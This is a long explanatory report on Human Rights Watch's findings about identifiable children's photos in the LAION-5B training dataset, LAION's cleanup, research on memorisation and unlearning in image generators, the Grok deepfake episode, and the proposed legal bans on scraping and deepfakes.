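# Human Rights Watch's campaign on children's data in AI training, and how AI developers responded

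## How children's photos entered LAION-5B and how they were found

LAION-5B is a public dataset of 5.85 billion web links to images, each with a caption. The German nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) released it in 2022. Several companies have used parts of it to train image generators, which are programs that turn written descriptions into pictures. In June and July 2024, Human Rights Watch reported that the dataset included links to identifiable photos of Brazilian and Australian children. Neither the children nor their families had agreed to this, and the organisation has since asked governments to ban the practice.

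Hye Jung Han, a children's rights and technology researcher at Human Rights Watch, did the research. *AI models illegally training on real children* (Roytburg, 2024) gives Han's account of how it began. Girls in Brazil had reported that classmates were using AI tools to make sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images) of them. Han wanted to know why the fakes were so convincing, and this led Han to the data used to train the tools.

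### From a family blog to an image generator

Suppose a parent posts a photo of a child's birthday on a personal blog. The image file has its own web address, or URL. The page's code often includes a short description of the image, called alt text, which screen readers use for people who cannot see the photo. The parent may have typed the child's name into the URL or the alt text, and the camera may have recorded the time and exact location in the file.

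Common Crawl, a nonprofit that uses automated bulk copying, or scraping, to build a public archive of much of the open web, eventually reaches the blog. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator can tell crawlers to stay out. But that helps only if somebody running the blog has used the file to block crawlers.

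LAION took image addresses and their alt text from Common Crawl's archive instead of crawling the web itself. It then used a machine learning model to discard pairs in which the text plainly did not fit the picture. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes the process in Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). The filter would discard a picture of an ant captioned as a fruit, but it would keep a birthday photo with an accurate caption, because it tested whether the text matched the picture and could not detect whether the picture was private.

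LAION-5B lists the photo as a row in a very large table. The row holds the URL, the caption, the picture's dimensions and a few machine-made scores, such as how likely the image is to be pornographic. It does not hold the photo itself, and LAION stresses in its statements that its datasets offer links to content on the public web and no images. According to Hong and colleagues, when one person found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for the records to be removed, a LAION author replied that the responsibility lay with the website that hosted them.

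A developer who wants to train a model downloads the table and runs a script that fetches each image from its link and saves it to the developer's own drives. The developer has no copy of the birthday photo until then. If the parent deletes the photo before the script runs, the script finds a dead link, but deleting it afterward doesn't remove the developer's copy. Thiel's team found that about 30 percent of the links it checked in 2023 were already dead, and nobody outside the companies can tell which of those pictures a developer had fetched before the links died.

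The last step is training. Tech Policy Press' *LAION5B, Stable Diffusion and the Original Sin of Generative AI* explains that image generators of the common "diffusion" type learn to reconstruct pictures that have been broken down into random noise, using the captions to link words to visual patterns. A trained model can then turn new noise into a new picture based on a user's request. The birthday photo slightly changes the model's internal numbers. LAION and Human Rights Watch disagree about whether a model can also reproduce such a photo almost exactly.

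Hong and colleagues say the developers of the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen used subsets of LAION-5B. But Google told the news site 404 Media that only the first research version of Imagen used LAION data, that the data came from the smaller LAION-400M, and that Google never released that version (*Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2023).

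No one in this process consults the parents, and each organisation can say another is responsible. According to O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, said LAION was responsible for checking and filtering the material. LAION advised against using the dataset in deployed products without careful investigation, but this advice was not binding.

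### Stanford's search for illegal images

The first serious count of children's images in LAION-5B, published in December 2023, was of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). 404 Media found that someone had already flagged a suspicious entry in August 2022 to Hugging Face, the platform that distributed the dataset, and that a LAION-5B engineer replied seven months later. Thiel began work on the count in about September 2023, after a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset.

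US law forbids most institutions to view child abuse images, even for research, so Thiel's team relied on hash matching. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a hash as a fingerprint that an algorithm computes from a file. Child protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so a computer can check a new image against them without anyone having to see it.

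Checking all 5.85 billion entries this way was impractical, so the team started with entries that LAION's own software had scored as probably unsafe, and with suspicious keywords. In total, the study covered more than 32 million entries (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023), or roughly half a percent of the dataset. The team sent the URLs of likely candidates to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known material. The fingerprint is a perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes such as resizing.

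Matches then went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff can legally view such images, and they removed the false matches. LAION-5B came with a mathematical summary of what each picture shows, and the team used the summaries of confirmed images to search for others with similar content. Thiel told Hendrix that a stray photo of a toaster among the confirmed images would have spoiled the search.

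In one round, the similarity search led to 88 PhotoDNA matches beyond the initial 27, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The initial matches came from the first segment of the dataset's multilingual part. A search around them returned 2,773 similar entries, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA found the 88 further matches among these. Only 43 of the 88 were distinct images; the others were repeats, with some pictures appearing up to eight times. Repetition is itself a problem because a model is more likely to imitate an image that appears often in its training data.

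The team added two more checks. It used a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn to look for abuse images that were not yet on any list, and the top results also went to the Canadian centre. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children supplied a list of exact, or cryptographic, fingerprints, which the team compared with those already in the dataset's table. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if any detail of the file changes, but it can be compared with the table even when the link to the image is dead.

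Press reports gave several totals for the child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and they measure different things. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, which O'Brien and Hadero rounded to "more than 3,200". Outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 lack outside confirmation but should not be read as false alarms. *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset* (David, 2023) gives a third figure, "at least 1,679 illegal images", whose relation to the other two is unclear. Stanford's record shows six revisions of the study in the week after publication, so the number may come from an early version, though that is a guess. The safest figure to use is the 1,008 verified instances. When LAION later cleaned the dataset, it removed 2,236 links, including those 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of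 Child Sexual Abuse*.

All of these figures are undercounts because the lists of known fingerprints are incomplete, many links had stopped working, and LAION's safety scores were only a rough guide to where to look. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30 percent higher, and that his "gut feeling" was two to five times higher.

Thiel also saw a risk in innocent pictures of children. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from such pictures and from adult pornography, and a model that has learned both can combine them. O'Brien and Hadero report that the study questioned whether any photo of a child should be used in an AI system without the family's consent.

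### The family photos that Human Rights Watch found

Han's two investigations were about those ordinary pictures. The first report, in June 2024, described 170 photos of children from at least 10 Brazilian states. In one, a two-year-old girl touches her newborn sister's fingers. Human Rights Watch could read both girls' names in the caption and the data inside the file, along with the name and precise location of the hospital in Santa Catarina where the baby had been born nine years earlier. Other photos showed children blowing out birthday candles, dancing in their underwear at home or giving a talk at school. Han told Roytburg that many of the photos came from parenting blogs or were stills from family YouTube videos with few views, and that the oldest dated from 1994.

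Human Rights Watch's second report, *Australia*, followed in July with 190 photos from every Australian state and territory. One caption gave the full names of two boys, their ages (three and four), and the name of their preschool in Perth. The organisation found no other information about the boys online. Some photos came from schools or from photographers whom families had hired. Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026) discussed the school photos again, after Australia's online safety regulator urged schools to review how they share images.

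Several photos showed First Nations children, whom captions identified as Anangu, Arrernte, Pitjantjatjara, Pintupi, Tiwi or Warlpiri. Human Rights Watch raised a harm here that is largely unrelated to deepfakes, because many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of photos of the dead during mourning. A family that takes down a photo still has no way to make a trained model stop drawing on it.

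A close-up of two boys pulling faces is the clearest example of an image that was not simply public. It came from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The uploader had set the video to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results but lets anyone with the link watch it. A crawler can find such a video if a public page links to it, but Human Rights Watch does not say how this one came into the archive. YouTube's terms forbid collecting information that might identify a person, including their face, except in certain circumstances, and Human Rights Watch considered this an apparent breach. YouTube did not respond to the organisation's request for comment.

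LAION objected to this part of the findings, telling Information Age that everything Human Rights Watch had obtained was publicly available (*Photos of Australian kids used to train AI without consent*). This is probably right in a narrow sense, since Common Crawl's software can only copy pages it can fetch. But Human Rights Watch's point was that hardly anyone had seen these photos and that a web search did not turn them up. A photo that only a few relatives had looked at could have been technically public for years before LAION indexed it with billions of others and gave the index to software developers.

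### What 5,850 pairs can tell

In both reports Human Rights Watch stated that it had reviewed less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset. As a fraction, 0.0001 percent is one in a million, so:

5,850,000,000 × 0.000001 = 5,850 pairs of image and caption.

Information Age gives the same number for the size of the Australian sample, but that number is better treated as a maximum because of the "less than".

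Han appears not to have drawn the pairs at random, so the count can't be scaled up to the whole dataset. If 190 of at most 5,850 randomly chosen pairs showed identifiable Australian children, the dataset would contain at least 190 million such photos. Australia has about 27 million people, so that would be about seven photos for every person in the country, which is not credible for a dataset that covers the whole world's web.

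Han's method for choosing the samples is not public. The two reports do not describe it, and neither does the footnoted submission that Human Rights Watch (2024) made to an Australian Senate committee that July. LAION called the samples "handpicked" and unrepresentative. A targeted search would have been easy enough, because LAION once ran a tool for searching the dataset by text, and anyone can still run the code. It is not known whether Han used such a tool.

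Researchers can estimate a total from a count only if they know each entry's chance of being picked. A search for "preschool" and "Perth" will return a high share of preschool photos from Perth because of the search terms, and that share would be much the same whether the dataset held a thousand such pictures or a million. Targeted searches still prove that the photos exist, and they set minimum counts of 170 for Brazil and 190 for Australia.

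So LAION was right that nobody can extrapolate from these samples, but this does little to weaken Human Rights Watch's claims that the photos were present and that its numbers were "likely to be a significant undercount". The second claim would be wrong only if Han had found nearly every such photo while looking at a millionth of the data. *Children's Personal Photos Are Powering AI Exploitation*, a Just Security essay that describes the same research, reports 41 children's photos among 600 images. Nobody can scale up this ratio either without knowing how the 600 were chosen. One of the children's photos showed a baby in Tennessee, and the file contained the location of her grandparents' house.

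The Stanford method, hash matching, would have missed almost everything in the two reports because it relies on fingerprints of known abuse images that child protection bodies have already collected. No such collection exists for photos of birthday parties, so someone has to look at each picture, read the caption and notice that together they identify a child. This partly explains why Han's review was so small. There was also no outside body to confirm the findings, although LAION acknowledged that the photos were in the dataset.

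### Audits of other datasets

Hong and colleagues did use a random sample of DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion links and captions that other researchers released in April 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. CommonPool also comes from Common Crawl, and its curators acknowledge a substantial overlap with LAION-5B. In April 2025 Hong's team downloaded 12.8 million pairs, a thousandth of the dataset, ran software over the captions and any text visible in the images, and checked the hits by eye. The team could therefore multiply its counts by about a thousand and state a margin of error. It confirmed 168 résumés of people with a traceable online presence, and from these it estimated that the full dataset contained between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés.

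The sample also contained credit cards, passports, driving licences and social security numbers. CommonPool's curators used a tool to blur faces, but Hong's team estimated that it missed at least 100 million images of real human faces. Users can also switch the blurring off.

The results on children are more limited than the headline numbers suggest. Keyword searches turned up birth certificates, a child's passport and a photo of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Like Han's finds, these show only that such material is present. To estimate how much there is, the team looked at websites that take part in certification schemes under the US children's privacy rule, which covers children under 13. It found 315 samples from these sites and estimated that the full dataset holds between 272,000 and 358,000 images from them. Most of the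 315 contained no personal information, and only 14 showed a child's face. Multiplying by a thousand gives roughly 14,000 such pictures, with a wide margin of error, from a few dozen sites that were trying to follow the rules. That figure excludes family blogs, where Han found so many photos. The text analysis also covered only English, so it could easily have missed Portuguese captions like those Han read.

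Hong's team found that 21.4 percent of the image links no longer worked by April 2025, though all of them had worked about two years earlier. The captions and URLs of those images were still in the table. If a parent had deleted a photo but its caption gave the child's name, anyone could still download the name.

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that NudeNet, a dataset for training software that detects nudity, also contained known abuse material. It examined 50 academic projects that had drawn on NudeNet and found that 13 had used the dataset itself and 29 had used the classifier or model.

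Counting ordinary photos of children across a whole dataset would require software that can recognise a child, and researchers have begun to build and test it. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) provides 1,675 hand-labelled images of children from a Google dataset for testing such software. In *Neglected Risks*, Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) cite Han's findings as a reason for their work. They asked models that can answer questions about pictures whether each image contained any children, using 272,245 images from #PraCegoVer, a Brazilian dataset, and 100,000 from Open Images V7.

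In their most refined question, they told the model to ignore children who face away or whose faces are not visible, because they judged that such pictures pose no significant privacy risk. The photos Han found suggest that they can. A picture of a child from behind, with a full name and a preschool in the caption, would stay in the dataset under that rule.

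## What LAION and other AI developers did in response

LAION took its datasets offline on December 19, 2023, the day before the Stanford study came out, and asked everyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although the Stanford researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. But LAION already knew that its data might contain illegal images. 404 Media found a chat message in which LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, said the team had tried to remove such images but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

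### How LAION cleaned the dataset

Between February and April 2024, LAION collected lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints of images. It received 2.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline for reporting child sexual abuse material, 14 million from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and 3,114 from Thiel. LAION had computed exact hashes of the images in LAION-5B a year earlier, to stop anyone from swapping the pictures behind the links, so its staff could compare hashes without opening the links. The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, the IWF list 18, and Thiel's list 1,714. Some links matched more than one list, and LAION removed 2,236 links in total.

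LAION called this number a "strict upper bound" because many of the links were probably dead. The bound applies only to images on the partners' lists, and exact hashes miss altered copies, so the number doesn't measure how much abuse material the dataset held.

LAION released Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version, in two editions on August 30, 2024, with about 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. For the first, LAION also removed about 65 million entries that had both a very high pornography score and suspicious keywords. For the second, it removed about 176 million entries, including most of the pornography.

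LAION handled the family photos separately. Its log for May 30, 2024 lists 399 links from Han, in batches of 41 and 358. On June 1, LAION confirmed that the dataset contained the children's photos and promised to remove them and report back. Human Rights Watch had received no confirmation of the removal by August 16. In its August announcement, LAION said that only some of the 399 links led to private information about children, but it had removed every match as a precaution.

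In September 2024 Human Rights Watch checked the new dataset and confirmed that the photos were gone. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* counts 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, while the earlier reports had counted 190 and 170 photos. The totals are higher probably because many photos show several children, and an average of about two per photo would give these totals. The reports describe siblings, classmates and a group of three boys with their arms around each other. LAION's second batch also contained 358 links, but these are web addresses rather than children, and the match with the Brazilian total is apparently a coincidence.

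In June 2024, Han told Roytburg that she wanted LAION to regularly remove children's data from the dataset and keep it out in future, and that LAION had committed to neither. LAION's spokesperson, Nate Tyler, did not answer the point directly. Re-LAION-5B contains only links from the old dataset, so it added no new photos of children. But LAION's other filters targeted pornography and abuse, so they would keep an ordinary birthday photo that Han had not seen.

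### What a removed link leaves in place

Removing a link from LAION-5B doesn't delete the photo from the website that hosts it, as Tyler pointed out. Common Crawl can copy the page again, and another dataset can link to the photo. CommonPool, a later dataset that overlaps with LAION-5B, may well include some of the same family photos.

LAION also can't control old copies of LAION-5B, but it offered their owners a safe way to clean them and strongly urged laboratories to use it. Owners compare the old table with the new one and delete every entry that is missing from the new one. Tens of millions of entries are missing and most are harmless, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links led to abuse images. Developers who have already downloaded the pictures must delete those files too.

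According to Human Rights Watch, LAION argued that children and their guardians were responsible for removing the photos from the internet, and that removing them was the most effective protection against misuse. It also asked Human Rights Watch to contact the families and encourage them to do so. Han replied in Roytburg's article that "the burden of responsibility should not be placed on children and parents".

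LAION has a point about future copying. Once a parent deletes the file, nobody can download it through any dataset that links to it, whereas LAION can correct only its own table. But the advice assumes that families know about the problem and control the photo. Some of the Australian pictures came from schools or hired photographers, and some had been online for a decade before LAION-5B existed. Few parents could have guessed that an obscure blog post was in the dataset. Deleting a photo also leaves its caption in the dataset, including any name. Only LAION can remove that caption from its dataset, so it remains responsible for doing so even if parents are responsible for deleting photos.

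### Whether a model can reproduce a family photo

Human Rights Watch said that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce identical copies of their training material. It cited *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), in which Nasr, Hayes and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model trained on 160 million images from LAION's data. LAION disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim.

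The team picked the 350,000 images that occurred most often in the training set and used the model to generate 500 pictures from each image's caption, or 175 million in all. A model that creates a picture from random noise should produce something different each time, so if at least 10 of the 500 pictures were nearly identical, the team suspected memorisation and compared them with the original. It found 94 near-copies using a strict numerical measure and 109 when people judged by eye, or about one for every 3,200 original images tested.

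Fifty-eight percent of the copies were photos with a recognisable person as the main subject. One was a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, which the model reproduced almost exactly when the team typed in her name. A photo of a named person is personal data, so LAION's denial was wrong as a general statement.

Family photos are much harder to extract, though. Most of the images the team extracted occurred at least 100 times in the training set, and a picture from a little-read blog may occur only once. The team also tried to extract the 10,000 images least like the rest of Stable Diffusion's training set and recovered none of them. It had more success with Google's Imagen, a larger model trained for longer on less data, and recovered 3 of the 500 most unusual images. Each of the three was unique in the training set, so a photo that occurs only once is at lower risk but isn't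 completely safe.

Later studies extended these results to other models and methods. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) extracted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, and found that removing duplicates from the training data did not fully prevent copying. Some of the copies were "templates", in which most of the picture stays the same and some parts vary.

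In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) recovered memorised images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using captions. They partly covered a picture in noise, had the model restore it, and repeated this thousands of times. The pictures often turned into memorised images, such as stock photos, watermarks and room scenes that many online shops reuse. These too are mostly pictures that recur across the web. They also cite earlier work which found that a model can train for longer before it starts to memorise images if its training set is larger.

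There is much less evidence about newer models. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues say in *Finding Dori* (2025) that developers now remove more duplicates, which reduces memorisation, and that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised captions. Human Rights Watch has not reported testing whether any model reproduces the photos Han found. LAION is probably right about most of those photos, even though its general denial was wrong.

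Human Rights Watch's complaint also goes beyond exact copying. Nasr and colleagues did not count a new but recognisable picture of Barack Obama as memorised, but warned that such pictures could still harm privacy. Han told Roytburg that the photos had "absolutely contributed" to the model's ability to produce realistic images of Brazilian children. This can be true even if the model never copies a photo, because it learns what children look like from many pictures. Nobody has measured what these 360 photos added, and the effect of any single one must be tiny.

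To make the deepfakes that prompted Han's research, the Brazilian girls' classmates used photos from the girls' social media profiles. Removing a girl's photo from LAION-5B would not have stopped them, because whoever makes such a fake supplies the victim's picture.

### Removing a photo from a trained model

Human Rights Watch said in September 2024 that models trained on the old dataset "cannot forget the now removed images". Researchers have since made progress on removing the influence of specific training data from a model, which they call unlearning. The surest method is to retrain the model without the images, but this is often too expensive.

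*Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that needs less computation. It briefly continues the training to maintain the model's performance on the images it should keep while worsening its performance on the image it should lose. In a test on six celebrity faces, a score for how closely the model could restore the original face fell from 0.87 to 0.36, and the general quality of its pictures held up. Training only to worsen performance on the unwanted image cut the score to 0.02 but ruined the model's other pictures. On Stable Diffusion, the new method reduced memorisation for nearly 90 percent of the captions tested. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering the model toward similar training images gives a better balance between forgetting and quality.

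Some methods for removing memorised images from a model only hide them. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested two that delete the parts of a model that seem responsible for a memorised image. One reduced the share of memorised images that the model reproduced from their captions from 98 to 20 percent, but the share rose to 99 percent when the team fed the model specially computed inputs instead of ordinary text. The other method reduced the share to zero, but it rose to 72 percent with such inputs. The team got more reliable results by retraining the model against these inputs.

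Researchers have also tried to remove whole concepts, such as nudity, instead of single images. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) compared twelve techniques for this in *eval-unlearn* and found significant trade-offs between removing the concept and preserving image quality.

The claim that AI models "cannot forget" is now too strong technically, but it still describes most families' position fairly well. A developer has to know which photo to remove and be willing to do the work. Researchers also measure success mainly by whether a model stops reproducing an image, which is little help in judging whether it has forgotten a photo it never reproduced. Developers cannot change copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

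### Stability AI and Stable Diffusion 1.5

IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that downloaded copies were the main obstacle with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the AI company Runway created with funding from Stability AI. Thiel's study called an older version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Stability AI told O'Brien and Hadero in December 2023 that it had not released that version, that it hosted only filtered versions, and that its filters kept "unsafe content" from reaching the models. It did not mention ordinary photos of children, which such a filter is not meant to remove. Stability AI has joined the IWF, whose work concerns abuse images.

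Thiel wanted platforms to stop offering the older model. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection doubted that this could undo its release: "We can't take that back." Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, the same week Re-LAION-5B came out. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation", so the company did not present it as a response to the findings. An unofficial mirror of the model was still online in August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*).

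### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024 a group of AI companies committed to "Safety by Design", a set of principles from the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human for preventing AI-made child sexual abuse material. The nonprofits asked every company to report on its progress each quarter. Portnoff reports in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* that Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed, while other companies agreed only to annual reports.

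The principles cover ordinary photos of children only when the dataset also contains adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, explain that Thorn and its partners recommend removing images of children from any such dataset, because a model trained on both kinds of image can combine them. The paper adds that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the recommendations. A developer could satisfy this recommendation by removing the adult sexual content and keeping every family photo, whether or not the families had agreed.

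Creţu and colleagues also tested what removing images of children from training data would achieve. They compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in captioned images, and the best found 94 percent of them. In a dataset of billions, the remaining 6 percent would amount to millions of pictures. The team then trained models on filtered data and asked them for a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for abuse material. The team needed at most 12 attempts to have a high probability of getting one, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Further training on 1,000 pictures of children removed most of the remaining protection.

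The filtered models were also worse at innocent requests, such as producing a playground when asked for a "playground" or a young woman when asked for a "mother". The team concluded that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps its model private and none when anyone can download and retrain it. This weakens the case for filtering as a defence against abuse images. It doesn't affect the privacy argument, since a filter that misses 6 percent of children still keeps the other 94 percent out of the training data.

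### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

Human Rights Watch said it could do its research only because LAION's dataset was open, and that the private datasets companies build "continue to go unexamined". LAION similarly argues that openness lets anyone inspect a dataset and report problems.

Companies have since disclosed some checks of their own. According to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in The Star, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 1 million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, and the "vast majority" came from Amazon. Amazon had compared its training data with hashes of known abuse images and said it removed the matches before training. Nearly all the reports came from scans of data that Amazon had obtained elsewhere, including from the public web.

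Pfefferkorn notes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and that the press mistook them for reports of huge numbers of AI-generated images. Amazon says none of its reports involved AI-generated material. It also set its matching threshold so loosely that a high percentage of the reports were false positives. Amazon's total is therefore a poor measure of how much abuse material its data contained, and it isn't comparable with LAION's 2,236 exact matches.

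The reports were of little use to investigators either. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, called them "inactionable" because they gave almost no information about where the material came from. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this limitation when it set up the reporting channel in 2024.

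Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data and have reported suspected abuse material to NCMEC. Meta and Anthropic said they scan theirs too. Anthropic had found nothing to report, and Meta would not say whether it had found any abuse material. McNulty said the reports from companies other than Amazon were few but detailed enough to pass to the police.

Human Rights Watch's statement therefore needs qualifying, because companies do examine private datasets for known abuse images. But the only searches they have described are for that material, and those would miss family photos. Outsiders can't check the results or look for anything else. Han could read the captions in LAION-5B, trace the children and send LAION the links to remove, but nobody outside Amazon can do the same with its data. The Star quotes Thiel as saying that companies should be more open about how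 they gather and analyse their training data.

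## The bans on scraping and deepfakes that Human Rights Watch asks for

After LAION removed the links that Han had reported, Human Rights Watch said that serious concerns remained and that governments should pass laws to protect all children's data. In a July 2024 submission to an Australian Senate committee, it had asked lawmakers to ban the scraping of children's personal data into AI systems and the "nonconsensual digital replication or manipulation of children's likenesses", and to give people harmed by AI a way to seek justice and remedy.

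Only the ban on copying or manipulating children's likenesses makes an exception for consent. A parent could agree to a film studio making a digital double of a child, but the scraping ban applies even if parents agree. Human Rights Watch's reason is that the way companies develop and use AI doesn't allow children or their guardians to consent meaningfully. This is convincing for LAION-5B, since nobody in 2015 could have told a parent what a developer would build with a blog photo in 2022.

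In July 2026 Human Rights Watch repeated both bans in a statement on Australia's planned privacy rules for children, but left out the word "nonconsensual". Read literally, the new wording would stop a parent from using AI to brighten a birthday photo. The organisation probably shortened its earlier demand, but lawmakers would need to restore the exception for consent.

Human Rights Watch considers laws against sexual deepfakes too narrow. In June 2024 Mark Dreyfus, then Australia's attorney general, proposed a ban on creating or sharing sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent. Australian law already treated such images of children as child abuse material. Human Rights Watch replied that this approach "misses the deeper problem" that children's personal data has no protection from misuse, including in other kinds of deepfake. A fake video of a child insulting a teacher,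 for example, would probably break neither law.

The organisation's main evidence of harm comes from schools. Its June 2024 report on Brazil counted at least 85 girls who said classmates had used AI to make sexually explicit deepfakes of them. That same month, about 50 girls from Melbourne reported that someone had made such deepfakes from their social media photos and circulated them online.

Between January and March 2026, Australia's eSafety commissioner, who regulates online safety, received more than 100 reports about anonymous accounts that targeted schools with images from the schools' own websites and social media pages. Much of the content involved AI-generated material, but it showed staff as well as children, so the figure is not a count of children in deepfakes.

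### Training on a photo and altering a photo

A photo can contribute to a deepfake in two ways. A developer can use it, with millions of others, to teach a model what people look like, or somebody can upload it to a finished tool and ask for an altered version. In the school cases, the photos from the girls' profiles were used in the second way.

Human Rights Watch connects scraping to deepfakes by arguing that training on photos of real children lets a model make a convincing clone of any child from "a handful of photos or even a single image". It adds that Australian children's photos help a model produce realistic pictures of Australian children, which "substantially amplifies" the risk that somebody will steal a child's likeness.

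The first half of this argument is sound, but it is much less clear that keeping children's pictures out of training would have protected the girls. Creţu and colleagues could still get models trained on filtered data to produce pictures of children, though the children looked older. Teenagers look more like adults than toddlers do, so a model trained on few pictures of children would probably still work on a teenager's photo. The uploaded picture also supplies the face, so the model doesn't need to have learned it.

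A scraping ban would therefore do little about the school cases, even if every developer obeyed it. It would also come too late to affect models that people have already downloaded. The ban on manipulating likenesses would address the school cases directly, because it applies to making the fake, regardless of how the developer trained the tool.

Privacy is a better justification for the scraping ban. A public dataset included the names, ages and whereabouts of the two boys from the Perth preschool. This would be a harm even if nobody made a deepfake of them, and a ban on deepfakes would not affect the dataset.

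The demand for a remedy applies to both uses, but it would help children targeted by deepfakes much more than children whose photos are in training datasets. A girl usually finds out if her classmates circulate a fake of her, while children almost never learn that their photos are in a dataset, so they can't complain.

### The Grok episode

Human Rights Watch does not specify whether its proposed deepfake ban should apply to the person who requests a fake or the company whose tool makes it. This distinction matters, for example, in the case of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X.

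On December 24, 2025, Musk encouraged people to try Grok's new image-editing feature. Users soon began using it to sexualise pictures of real people, mostly women and in some cases children. xAI's terms of service already prohibited sexualising children and violating privacy, but the tool had no apparent safeguards to enforce those terms, according to *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools*, an article in The Progressive by a Human Rights Watch staff member.

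The article reports that Grok generated roughly 4.4 million images on X in nine days, and that nearly half contained sexualised imagery of women. It does not explain the method behind these figures or give a number for children. The total includes harmless pictures, and some of the sexualised images showed invented people. The figures therefore indicate how heavily people used the feature, but not how many real people it harmed.

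X promised strong action against illegal content on January 3, 2026, and restricted the feature to paying subscribers on January 9. On January 14 it pledged to stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and said it would block the generation of such pictures from scratch, but only in places where they are illegal. Human Rights Watch called these steps insufficient. The last step supports the organisation's case for legislation, because X made the protection depend on whether a country had a law.

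xAI did not respond when Human Rights Watch asked for comment. Governments reacted faster than they had to the LAION-5B findings. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, California and the European Commission opened investigations, and attorneys general in 35 US states demanded that xAI stop producing sexually abusive deepfakes. The US Take It Down Act, which was to take full effect that May, punishes people who publish nonconsensual intimate images and makes platforms remove specific images on request. Human Rights Watch objected that it does not hold platforms accountable for abuse on a large scale.

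In its February 2026 article, Human Rights Watch asked governments to require AI companies to build in technical measures that block attempts to create such images. It wanted platforms to disclose how their systems are trained and used, and what action they take against sexually explicit deepfakes. It also called for rigorous audits of image generators under strict regulatory oversight, and said a company that cannot reduce a product's harms should consider withdrawing it. It asked regulators to keep content moderation lawful, necessary and proportionate.

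None of these demands would ban scraping, which fits the case because users supplied or pointed to the pictures that Grok altered. The demands also place responsibility on the company, at least for sexual deepfakes. A company can block a type of request for every user at once, while a law aimed at users can only punish them individually, after the fact.

### Australia's draft Children's Online Privacy Code

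Australia is the best place to test what a scraping ban would add to ordinary privacy rules. Its government had committed to a Children's Online Privacy Code before Human Rights Watch published its Australian findings, and Parliament passed the necessary law in December 2024. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, published a draft on March 31, 2026, and took comments until June 5. The OAIC received 135 written submissions and 425 responses from children, young people, parents and carers.

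OAIC's draft *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026) does not explicitly ban scraping, but its general rules could stop a good deal of AI training. Suppose a parent uploads a birthday photo to a family photo-sharing app, and the app's developer wants to train an image generator on it.

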